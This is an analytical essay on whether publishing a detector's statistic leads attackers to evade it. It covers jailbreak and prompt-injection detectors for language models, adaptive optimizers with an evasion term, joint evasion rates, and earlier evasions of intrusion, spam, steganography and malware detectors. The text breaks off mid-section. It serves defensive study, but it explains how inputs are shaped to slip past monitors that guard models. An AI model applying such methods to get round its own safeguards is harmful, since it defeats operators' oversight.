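# Published detection statistics and the attacks that evade them

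## What a detection statistic is, and what publishing one reveals

In computer security, a detector is a program that sorts harmful inputs from harmless ones, as spam filters and virus scanners do. Newer detectors guard language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, and against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. Many detectors reduce each input to a single number, the detection statistic, and compare that number with a threshold.

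Defenders often publish the statistic they rely on, in a research paper or as open code. Other researchers have often then developed attacks that keep the statistic in its normal range. This order of events cannot establish that publishing a detector causes its defeat.

### Thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a statistic s(x) from an input x and flags x when s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. One of the simplest statistics for text is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Some automatically generated attacks contain unreadable strings of characters, which raise perplexity, and two of the earliest filters in *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, flag prompts with high perplexity. Other detectors compute s(x) from the model's internals, such as its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent an input at each layer. A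 trained classifier is also a detector of this kind when it outputs a probability of harm as s(x) and the operator chooses τ.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering τ raises both, so defenders tend to set the threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored 200 harmless prompts with each detector they tested and set the threshold so that the detector flagged ten of them (5%).

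A detector's false positive rate and true positive rate both depend on the inputs used to measure them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a hidden-state detector to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark, which resemble harmful ones in wording. The true positive rate varied even more. A filter based on how probable a text is, closely related to the perplexity filter, blocked all 100 prompts that carried one kind of attack string and none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. A published detection rate is measured on a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can use different ones.

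Papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working detector uses only one. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss every attack that matters, because an attacker only needs to get an input's score below that one threshold.

### Attack optimizers and the evasion term

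An attack optimizer is a program that repeatedly changes an input to improve a score measuring the attacker's goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such programs as a loop of four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them, select the better ones, and update the method of proposing. Some programs propose candidates by following the model's gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would most improve the score, while others use reinforcement learning or a search that mutates earlier candidates. People can also run the loop by trial and error, and Nasr and colleagues tested this in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

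If the score measures only the attacker's goal, the optimizer may well produce inputs that look strange to a detector. An adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the particular defense in mind, changes the score. In its general published form the optimizer minimizes

J(x) = A(x) + λ · E(x)

where A(x) is the attacker's own score, lower when the input comes closer to the goal, and E(x) is the evasion term, which penalizes inputs that the detector would flag. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts against the first. At λ = 0 the attack ignores the detector. At a very high λ the optimizer returns inputs that look harmless because they do no harm. Zhang and colleagues write the two weights as 1 − λ and λ, which amounts to the same thing.

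Publication enters through E(x). Someone who wants to write the term down has to know, or guess, what the detector measures.

### The joint evasion rate

An attack that defeats the model and sets off the alarm has failed in one respect, and an attack that slips past the detector and gets a refusal has failed in another. The number of interest is the joint evasion rate, the share of attempts that both achieve the goal and escape detection. Zhang and colleagues compute it as

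joint evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − true positive rate)

In an invented example, one attack succeeds on 60% of attempts and the detector flags 95% of those successes, so the joint evasion rate is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. A second attack succeeds on only 50% of attempts, but the detector flags 20% of those successes, so its joint evasion rate is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%. The second attack is therefore more than ten times as effective against the guarded system, even though its success rate is lower.

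The multiplication is exact only when success and escape are uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the full identity for two safeguards facing the same input, and the algebra holds for any two yes-or-no events. With a for the attack success rate, m for the share of attempts that the detector misses, and ρ for the correlation between success and escape,

joint evasion rate = a·m + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·m(1 − m))

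For the second invented attack, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on ρ. The correction can be large in practice. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on Llama-2, an open model that refuses readily, a hidden-state detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed how many succeeded, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. Multiplying the two rates would have implied that the detector stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks. Counting the attempts that both evade the detector and succeed against the model avoids this problem. Where a paper gives only the separate rates, their product is an estimate.

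The success rate also has a weakness, because it depends on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, judged the same attacks in several ways. One family of translation-based attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes, the model only translated the request back into English.

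The chance of evading a detector also grows with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The 3% joint evasion rate above becomes about 46% over twenty attempts. However, nineteen out of every twenty attempts would trigger the detector, and an operator who suspends accounts after a few alarms would end the series early. Research benchmarks seldom include such suspensions.

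### What an attacker may know

Since 2017, researchers have commonly tested detectors against three levels of attacker knowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) adapted these levels from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues. An unaware attacker does not know a detector is in place and attacks the bare model. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but does not have its fitted parameters or the exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all of these. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses the same three levels for detectors of altered images.

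Testing a detector at all three levels helps show whether keeping its design secret could make a difference. Secrecy does not help if the detector fails against an unaware attacker, since the attack never used the design, and it is unnecessary if the detector withstands a fully informed attacker. Secrecy can make a difference only between these two cases, where the gap between the results at two levels roughly measures how much the extra knowledge helps the attacker.

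Researchers use the term "zero-knowledge" differently. Carlini and Wagner use it for an attacker who is unaware of the detector, while Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, use it for one who sends queries to a system and learns from the replies, and who may know that a detector is there. Knowing about the detector is also separate from having access to the model. White-box access means full access to a system's internals, and black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. An attacker can have a complete copy of an open model without knowing about the filter that a company has put in front of it, or can have read every paper about the filter but have access only through a chat window. Nasr and colleagues vary the access but assume an attacker who knows the defense, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century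 rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

### What a defender can publish

"Publishing a detector" can mean several things, some of which reveal more than others. The table lists them for a perplexity filter, from least to most revealing.

| What the defender publishes | For a perplexity filter | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Attack prompts tend to surprise a language model | The exact measure |
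| The formula | How to compute the perplexity score, and over what length of text | The language model that does the scoring, and the threshold |
| The code | A program that computes the score | Fitted values, unless they come with the program |
| The fitted parameters and threshold | The scoring model and cut-off in actual use | Any secret key |
| The secret key | A random value, different for each deployment, that alters the scoring | Nothing |

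Most detectors have no key, so the fourth row is full disclosure for them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) lists what full knowledge includes for one jailbreak detector that reads hidden states: its designers' calibration examples, the directions they fitted from those examples in the model's internal representation, and the thresholds. A typical paper gives the formula and perhaps the code, and the reader has to reconstruct the rest.

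Reconstruction is sometimes easy. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the system measures), the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm, and can collect similar data, can train a substitute and study it. Where the training data is public, publishing the formula may come close to publishing the parameters. But published code can also be less useful than it appears. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the released code behind 211 papers on defending image classifiers and reproduced 46. Most of the rest failed because of problems such as outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

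Defenders also disclose things without publishing anything. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists a system's responses to queries among the things attackers may know, and any detector that blocks some messages and passes others reveals those responses. Biggio and Roli add that even an outsider without documents knows what task a system performs, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on and what sort of features it uses. Complete secrecy is therefore not a realistic alternative to publication, and defenders are in practice choosing how much to add to what an attacker can already infer.

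### Four claims in one question

The statement that publishing a detection statistic leads to its evasion can combine up to four claims, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

The weakest claim is that an evading attack appears at some point after publication. A measured joint evasion rate supports it if the threshold is one a defender could accept. The share of published detectors that have been evaded is harder to estimate. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 1,652 papers that possibly proposed defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. They also counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Both figures cover all kinds of defense, not only detectors. We can't assume the remaining defenses work, because many have probably never been seriously attacked.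 Breaking a single defense rarely counts as a research contribution, and attack papers tend to take on eight to thirteen at a time.

The claim that an attack uses the published statistic needs separate evidence. An evasion term built from that statistic is good evidence, and a comparison run without the term is better, since it shows whether the term helped the attack evade detection. Sometimes the term is unnecessary. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested its own detector against an attack that optimized only the model's tendency to refuse, not the detector's score. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to one model, and the detector flagged none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's text-probability filter did no better against prompts that an optimizer had produced with no defense in place. The way those prompts were constructed made them fluent,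 without a perplexity penalty in the attacker's score. Both detectors were public, but neither failure depended on the attacker having read about the detector.

To say that publication caused an attack is to say that the attack would not have appeared without it. Dates cannot settle this, because an adaptive attack has to come after the detector it adapts to, whether or not anyone published the design. Experiments that hold the detector fixed and vary what the attackers know are more useful. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, did this for a filter that Uber runs in front of its customer-service agents. They found that the exact list of permitted requests helped automated attackers most, while the identity of the underlying model added nothing once they knew that a filter was present. Such experiments measure how much each piece of information helps attackers, but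 not whether attackers would have obtained it without publication. The best evidence for that would be a record of how comparable detectors fared when their owners kept them secret. Such records are scarce, since researchers mostly study the detectors they can get hold of.

The last claim, that people outside research use the attack, matters most in practice. Evidence for it has to come from captured malware, mail from real inboxes, operators' logs and tools on sale to criminals, not from success rates in papers, however high. In the case of spam, this claim holds while the causal one remains in doubt. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers misspelled telltale words, then moved their text into images in 2005, and then added noise to the images once filters could extract the text. Spammers can test a trick by checking whether the mail arrives, so connecting such a change to a publication would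 require more specific evidence, such as code copied from a paper, or a change aimed at a quantity that nobody could have worked out from delivery results alone.

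## Intrusion detection, spam and hidden messages, 1996 to 2010

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Some systems search for signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, so they tend to miss new attacks. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it.

### System calls and mimicry attacks

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) measured normality through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. During training, the detector records which calls occur one place after each call, two places after it, and so on up to k places. It then looks for unrecorded pairs in new traces. A trace of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, and the detection statistic is the share of them that are new. In a worked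 example with k = 3, changing one call in a trace of eight produces 4 mismatches among 18 pairs, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues trained the detector on 112 test messages sent through sendmail, a common mail program. Three kinds of successful attack on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3% with the longest window. The attacks therefore disturbed the statistic, but the group set no threshold, so the results include no true or false positive rate. They expected the method to miss some attacks, such as an intruder using someone else's account. They also hoped that the records of normal behavior would differ between sites, so that an intrusion that worked at one might fail at another.

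Six years later, Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied attacks that imitate a program's normal calls while doing harm, which they called mimicry attacks. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

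M is usually large, because an attacker can pad a sequence with calls that don't change its effect. A detector that looks only at the last few calls is a simple kind of machine, and standard algorithms can either find a sequence in the overlap or prove there is none.

Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a successor to the 1996 detector. pH caught the unmodified exploit, and their search at first found no version that would evade detection. After they changed what the exploit did, keeping it about as harmful, the search found a sequence with no mismatches, which would pass at any threshold. They never ran the new sequence against a machine protected by pH, and they tested only one exploit on one server program. Their result proves that an evading sequence existed, but it can't be used to calculate a joint evasion rate.

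Wagner and Soto chose to attack pH mainly because it was the only detector of its kind whose source code they could obtain, and they wrote that they would have liked to examine several others. The unavailable detectors were not necessarily safer, and Wagner and Soto expected their method to work on similar designs. They also doubted that differences between sites would protect anyone, since computers with the same software and settings should produce similar records, but they did not test this.

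Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors also check each system call's arguments and whether the call failed, and they urged designers to release their code and analyze evasion themselves. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, report that other researchers responded with detectors that also examine the call stack, the record of which functions a program is running. A newer mimicry attack then evaded most detectors based on system calls. All of these attacks came from researchers, but Wagner and Soto noticed that the exploit they had picked, like many others, included a routine for escaping a common confinement measure, so working attackers were already adapting to defenses that had become widespread.

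### Byte frequencies and blending attacks

Wang and Stolfo (2004), in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied anomaly detection to the contents of network packets. Their detector, PAYL, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet. From normal traffic to one service it learns the average frequency ȳᵢ of each byte value i and its standard deviation σᵢ, separately for packets of different lengths. The detection statistic for a new packet with frequencies xᵢ is

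d(x, ȳ) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ȳᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A departure counts for more when that byte's frequency is usually steady. On a public collection of test traffic from 1999, PAYL detected 57 of 97 attacks with a false positive rate below 1% on each service.

Wang and Stolfo thought that PAYL would resist mimicry because an attacker who knew the public formula would still have to observe a site's private traffic for a long time to imitate it.

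A group at Georgia Tech outlined an attack on byte-frequency detectors in the same year, and Fogla and colleagues published the full study in 2006. A polymorphic attack changes its appearance each time it spreads, which defeats signatures. Their polymorphic blending attack also adjusts its byte frequencies to match normal traffic. They assumed that the attacker already controls a computer that communicates with the target and can observe some of that communication. The attacker's estimate of the normal profile settled after 8 to 40 packets, depending on packet length and the version of PAYL, so keeping the profile private offered little protection against an attacker with this access.

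Fogla and colleagues also tested CLET, an attack tool published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 2003, a year before PAYL appeared. CLET padded attacks to bring their byte frequencies closer to normal. PAYL caught every CLET attack, and could have done so at thresholds that flagged fewer than one harmless packet in 10,000. The blending attack evaded PAYL at those thresholds, and at least one version also evaded it at thresholds that flagged one harmless packet in ten.

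The general idea of imitating byte frequencies did not depend on PAYL's publication. Knowing PAYL's formula probably made the imitation better, but comparing the blending attack with CLET doesn't show by how much, because the two also encoded their contents differently. CLET was available to anyone, but Fogla and colleagues gave no evidence that criminals were using blending attacks.

### Anagram and the secret mask

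Fogla and colleagues suggested that a detector could make a random choice during training that attackers would have to guess, and credited the idea to a conversation with Stolfo, one of PAYL's designers. Stolfo's own group was developing something similar. In 2006 Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, presented a detector that records which short runs of bytes, called n-grams, occur in normal traffic, without counting how often. Its statistic is the share of a packet's n-grams that are new:

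score = N_new / T

where T is the total number of n-grams in the packet. Matching the overall frequency of single bytes doesn't make their order familiar. With runs of five bytes, Anagram detected all the worms and other attacks in one test at a false positive rate of about 0.006%. Counting frequencies of the same runs gave about 0.09%.

Wang and colleagues built Anagram in response to the Georgia Tech group's attack on PAYL, their earlier detector. The Georgia Tech group supplied the program that generated its blending attacks, and Wang and colleagues adapted it for use against Anagram by padding the attacks with ordinary text from the target website. Anagram still detected every variant, because at least 15% of each packet's n-grams belonged to the attack code and were unfamiliar. Detecting them all meant accepting a false positive rate of up to about 0.1%.

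They also added a secret. Each Anagram sensor draws a random mask that divides every packet into two parts. It scores the parts separately and uses the higher score:

score = maxᵢ (N_new,i / Tᵢ)

The method is public and only the operator knows the mask, which follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher's security should rest on a key the operator can change. Masking left the average false positive rate about the same but made it vary more. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on their ordinary test attacks, and did not report a trial of masked Anagram against an attacker trying to discover the mask. They also considered an extreme attack made almost entirely of normal padding. Catching it could mean flagging 10% to 25% of all packets, and they proposed sending the flagged packets to a slower, more thorough check.

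Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) explicitly proposed applying Kerckhoffs's principle to intrusion detection by including a key in the detection algorithm. In a later system, KIDS, both the learned model and the anomaly score depend on a key.

Researchers eventually broke both schemes. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker who can send chosen inputs to Anagram for a short time can recover its mask, and can then evade Anagram more easily than if it had used no mask. The paper also proposed a simple countermeasure. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) found that a small number of queries could reveal KIDS's key if the attacker got feedback on them. Unlike a good cipher, these detectors gave away their keys through their outputs. The later discussion of publication and secrecy covers whether secret keys are a good general answer to evasion.

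### Spam filters and good words

MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) places the spammers' misspelling of telltale words before August 2002, when a widely read essay changed spam filtering.

That essay was by the programmer Paul Graham. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed a filter that learns from a user's own mail which words indicate spam. In simplified form, if a word occurs in a fraction s of spam messages and a fraction h of legitimate ones, its spam probability is p = s/(s + h). The filter selects the most telling words in a message and combines their probabilities into one detection statistic:

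P = Πpᵢ / (Πpᵢ + Π(1 − pᵢ))

Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) traced the first papers applying this kind of statistics to spam to 1998, before his own work. His results still drew attention. In a weblog note, *A plan for spam*, Willison (2002) reported that Graham's filter missed 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ* later listed nine such filters for the mail program Outlook alone.

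Readers saw at once that publishing the method might be a problem. One commenter on Slashdot (2002), a technology news site, asked what would happen when clever spammers got hold of the analysis. Graham was optimistic because spammers still had to deliver their message. Filters of this kind also learn separately for each user, so spammers have no single list of word probabilities to study and, as with PAYL, the fitted values stayed private even though the method was public.

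The obvious weakness is that innocent words can offset suspicious ones. If a message contains three words with a spam probability of 0.9 each, the odds that it is spam are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and P is 99.9%. Adding three words with a probability of 0.1 each brings the odds back to even and P down to 50%. Adding words typical of legitimate mail is called a good-word attack.

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding common English words to spam worked against one of the two open-source filters they tested. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured this attack more thoroughly on two types of filter, one of them similar to Graham's. An attacker who got no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. If the attacker could send test queries to the filter, 30 words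 were enough. These figures are close to joint evasion rates because the advertisement stays in the message, although nobody measured whether the padding made recipients less likely to buy anything.

Lowd and Meek described good-word attacks as already one of the most common techniques among spammers, so this evasion was used outside research. It appeared within three years of Graham's essay, but spammers may not have needed the essay, because they can see which of their messages arrive. Such feedback reduced the number of words needed from 150 to 30. Neither attack, with or without feedback, required the filter's private word probabilities.

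*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who chooses the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message through. The filter accounts for this by calculating how likely each apparently legitimate message is to be spam altered in this way. In the paper's experiments, this filter did much better against an adapting spammer than one trained without accounting for such changes. But the model assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other, including the spammer's penalties, which real filters can only estimate.

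The study of good words led directly to another defense. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) divided each message into several parts and called the whole message spam if any part looked like spam, so good words in one part no longer cancelled out bad words in another. Anagram's masked sensors had used much the same principle.

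### Hidden messages in images

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file, often an image. A detector tests whether an image contains a message. Papers in this field often call this test an "attack," but the sender is the one evading detection.

A simple way to hide data is to replace the lowest bit of each pixel's value with a bit of the message. This changes a value by at most one, too little to see. It can, however, turn 100 into 101 and 101 into 100, while neither can become 99 or 102. As a result, the two values in each such pair become about equally common. Westfeld and Pfitzmann (1999), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, tested for this with the chi-square statistic:

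χ² = Σₖ (n₂ₖ − eₖ)² / eₖ, with eₖ = (n₂ₖ + n₂ₖ₊₁)/2

Here n₂ₖ is the number of pixels with the even value 2k, and eₖ is the number expected if both values in the pair were equally common. For example, if an untouched image has 70 pixels with the value 100 and 30 with the value 101, the pair contributes (70 − 50)²/50 = 8 to the sum. If a long message evens out the counts to 50 each, the pair contributes zero. An unusually low χ² is therefore a sign of a hidden message. The test worked well on messages that filled an image or one continuous part of it, but less well on short messages scattered at random.

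Two years later, Provos (2001) responded in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis* with a version of the program OutGuess that preserves the published statistic the chi-square test relies on. OutGuess hides data in JPEG images, which store numbers called coefficients instead of pixel values. It uses some coefficients for the message and adjusts others so that the total count of each value stays the same. The chi-square test therefore can't detect the message, however low an operator sets the threshold for suspicion. The same paper also extended the chi-square test to detect scattered messages from programs that made no such corrections.

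OutGuess's corrections preserved the counts but changed more of the image. One year after OutGuess had defeated the published test, *Attacking the OutGuess* (Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea, 2002) showed how to detect it using a different property, the abruptness of the borders between the blocks of 8 by 8 pixels into which JPEG divides an image. Changes to the coefficients make those borders slightly more abrupt. The test hides a further message in the suspect image and measures how much the abruptness increases. It increases less if the image already contains a message, and the detector uses the difference to estimate that message's length.

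There was little sign that people outside research were widely using the published evasions. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, searched two million images from the auction site eBay and found no hidden messages. Their tests could recognize only certain programs, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of steganography.

By 2009, detectors had moved from single statistics to trained classifiers that used hundreds of measurements. The one Pevný, Bas and Fridrich published that year models the differences between neighboring pixels. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* (Pevný, Filler and Bas, 2010) introduced HUGO, a program designed around an extended version of the same measurements. HUGO scores each possible pixel change by how much it disturbs those measurements, then hides the message using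 the changes with the lowest total score. This total corresponds to the evasion term in an attack optimizer.

HUGO's designers extended the model to more than ten million features, because a program that preserves only the features one published detector measures can leave traces elsewhere, as OutGuess had. HUGO could hide messages seven times as long as those hidden by an older method, which randomly raises or lowers pixel values by one, without being easier to detect. Two of HUGO's three designers had also worked on the detector, so they would have known how it worked even if it had not been published.

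HUGO's designers then released the program and invited others to detect it in a public contest, which ran from 2010 to 2011. About half of the contest's 1,000 images contained messages, and contestants had to identify which ones. The best team classified 80.3% of the images correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The team combined many models of the relations between neighboring pixels, and its members developed this approach into the "rich models" that became a standard basis for later detectors.

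## Signals used against malware, bots and fake video, 2007 to 2026

Researchers carried out most of the evasions described so far, with spam as the main exception. Since about 2007, collections of captured malware, internet scans and security companies' records have made it easier to track what people outside research do after a detection signal becomes public.

### Byte entropy and packed malware

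Malware authors often pack their programs. They store the real code in compressed or encrypted form and add a short routine that restores it in memory when the program runs, so a scanner that only reads the file can't examine the code. Legitimate companies also pack software, sometimes to make it harder to reverse-engineer, so packing is a reason to inspect a program more closely but doesn't prove that it is malicious.

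Packing changes how often each byte value occurs in a file, and byte entropy measures this. If byte value i makes up a share pᵢ of the file, the entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A file's byte entropy ranges from 0 bits, when every byte is the same, to 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. Suppose a file contains only four values, in shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. If the four values were equally common, the entropy would be 2 bits.

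Most ordinary files use byte values unevenly, like the first example. English text uses only some of the 256 values, and machine code repeats the same common instructions. Compression shortens a file by removing these patterns, which leaves the byte values almost equally common. Encryption has the same effect because its output should look random. In *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020) cite an average of 4.7 bits for English text and measured about 6.2 for the code in 1,000 ordinary Windows program files. Several widely used analysis tools treat anything above 7.0 as packed.

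Malware analysts published an early test of this kind in 2007. It divided a program into blocks of 256 bytes and flagged the program if the average entropy of its blocks exceeded 6.677 and the highest exceeded 7.199. A block this short rarely contains all 256 byte values, so even random data scores only about 7.2. The thresholds came from packed copies of 100 ordinary Windows programs. The analysts already expected that a sophisticated malware author could lower the score by padding encrypted code with redundant bytes. For example, a file that is half random-looking data and half a single repeated value has an entropy of about 5 bits, well below that of ordinary code.

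According to Mantovani and colleagues, a 2010 theoretical study described other ways to lower entropy, and in 2012 researchers found this kind of padding in the Zeus malware family. Later studies mostly treated such cases as rare exceptions.

To find out how rare low-entropy packed malware was, Mantovani and colleagues randomly sampled 50,000 Windows programs submitted between 2013 and 2019 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. More than twenty products had flagged each program as malicious, and its entropy was below 7.0 both overall and in every section. The researchers ran each program in a monitored virtual machine and counted it as packed if it wrote a substantial amount of code to memory and executed it. Of the 46,295 programs that did enough to be judged, 14,583 (31.5%) were packed. A further 11.6% kept packed code in parts of the file that the entropy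 checks had skipped.

These percentages apply to files chosen for their low entropy, so they don't measure the share of all malware, or of all packed malware, that avoids a high score. They also combine seven years of data, so they can't show a trend.

The group then worked out how each of the 14,583 programs had disguised its code.

| Method | Share of packed files | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
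| Padding with repetitive bytes | 8.0% | Lowers it |
| Re-encoding in a smaller set of symbols | 4.4% | Lowers it |
| Replacing each byte value with a fixed substitute | 35.5% | None |
| Reordering the bytes | 0.3% | None |
| Replacing byte values with substitutes that vary by position | 49.7% | Raises it slightly |
| Unknown | 2.1% | Unknown |

Only the first two methods lower entropy, and together they account for 12.4% of the packed files, or about 4% of the 46,295. The other packed files use scrambling too weak to raise entropy much. Some malware authors may have chosen weak scrambling to stay under the threshold, but it is also easy to write and is enough to hide code from a scanner that searches for known sequences. Almost half of the packed files came from three malware families, so there were fewer independent decisions than files.

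In a few cases the intention is fairly clear. One program's authors packed it conventionally, which gave an entropy of 7.63, and then re-encoded the result to lower the entropy to 6.57. Mantovani and colleagues also examined 476 files from targeted campaigns by well-resourced groups and found low-entropy packing in 15%, less than half the rate in the main sample. Classifiers trained on entropy and many other properties still missed between 12% and 33% of the low-entropy packed files.

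### Ransomware that encrypts part of a file

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. A document that suddenly looks random has probably been encrypted, so measures of randomness help detect ransomware while it is running.

In August 2021, the security company Sophos reported that LockFile, a ransomware family that had emerged in July, encrypted only parts of each document, which left the result statistically similar to the original. Sophos's technical analysis, *LockFile ransomware's box of tricks* (Loman, 2021), describes this as an attempt to defeat ransomware detection tools. The attackers were thus targeting the statistical difference between normal and encrypted files, a general property that many products could have been measuring in different ways.

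Another security company later reported that other groups were adopting the method widely. However, SentinelOne's *Ransomware Developers Turn to Intermittent Encryption to Evade Detection* describes speed as a second advantage, because encrypting less data takes less time. A faster attack gives the victim less opportunity to interrupt it, so criminals who knew nothing about statistical tests would still have had a reason to copy LockFile. A count of the ransomware families that encrypt files partially would therefore not show how many were designed to evade a detector.

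### Inferring cause from timing

Analysts published a byte entropy test in 2007, a study of how to defeat it followed in 2010, and researchers found a countermeasure in real malware in 2012. These dates are consistent with publication leading to evasion, but also with malware authors discovering the problem themselves. They can run a new program through commercial scanners before releasing it and keep changing it until none of them flags it. Scanners usually don't report which property of a file triggered the alarm, so published research may still have helped malware authors interpret the results.

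Researchers can estimate how much evasion would have occurred without publication by extending the earlier trend or following a similar signal that stayed private. Both estimates fail if something else changed around the time of publication, such as an update to the software attackers use.

Publishing a detection method can also lead to evasion indirectly, because more companies then build the method into their products, which blocks more attackers and gives them a reason to adapt. A secret method used just as widely might have provoked the same response.

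Security companies tend to write about signals that attackers have begun to change, and have less reason to report that an old signal still works. A collection of such reports will therefore make it look as if evasion follows publication more often than it does.

### Fingerprints of encrypted connections

Web browsers and other programs use a protocol called TLS to set up encrypted connections. The program first sends an unencrypted greeting that includes a list of the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the greeting can serve as a fingerprint of the software. Websites can use this fingerprint to detect a bot that claims to be an ordinary browser but sends an unusual greeting.

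Three researchers at the software company Salesforce developed JA3, a public method for summarizing the greeting that a program sends to open an encrypted connection. JA3 combines the protocol version, the supported encryption methods and some other technical options into a short code. A defender can compare this code with those of known browsers and attack tools. The detection statistic is therefore usually whether the code matches an entry on a list, and a change to any of the combined details produces a different code.

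Salesforce released JA3 in 2017, but Akamai's *Bots Tampering With TLS to Avoid Detection* traces the idea to work by Ivan Ristić in 2009, followed by other public work in 2012 and 2015. Akamai, which delivers and protects a large share of web traffic, published its own fingerprint counts on May 15, 2019, according to SC Media's *Spike in Bots using 'Cipher Stunting' to avoid threat detection*. In August 2018, Akamai had observed 18,652 distinct fingerprints worldwide and no evidence of tampering. In early September, bots began to randomize the list of encryption methods they send when opening a connection, mainly on the sites of airlines, banks and dating services. Akamai's count reached 255 million by the end of October and 1,355,334,179 by the end of February 2019.

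The increase between the last two figures is more than fivefold, although Akamai's post describes it as nearly 20%. The post is also inconsistent about when the tampering began, placing its origins in early 2018 but reporting no sign of it that August.

The totals are a poor guide to how many attackers were involved. Ten items can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so a single program that shuffles its list can produce millions of fingerprints. Akamai attributed the randomization, with a high degree of certainty, to a tool written in Java. Randomizing the greeting defeated a search for known codes, but Akamai could still recognize the traffic and follow it across its customers' sites.

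The tampering began about a year after JA3's release and nine years after the first public work, so publishing the basic idea had no rapid effect that Akamai could see. JA3 may have contributed by making fingerprinting easier to adopt, and Akamai noted that many security products already used such methods. But a bot's operator also sees directly when a website starts refusing the bot's requests, and Akamai reported no evidence that the tool's author had worked from JA3 or any other published method.

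### A stray space in Cobalt Strike

Security testers use a commercial program called Cobalt Strike to imitate attackers. Criminals and state-backed groups use it for real attacks, often with pirated copies. Its users run servers that control the computers they have broken into. An analyst at the security company Fox-IT noticed that these servers put an unnecessary space in their replies to web requests. The space came from NanoHTTPD, the open-source web server that Cobalt Strike's web server was based on.

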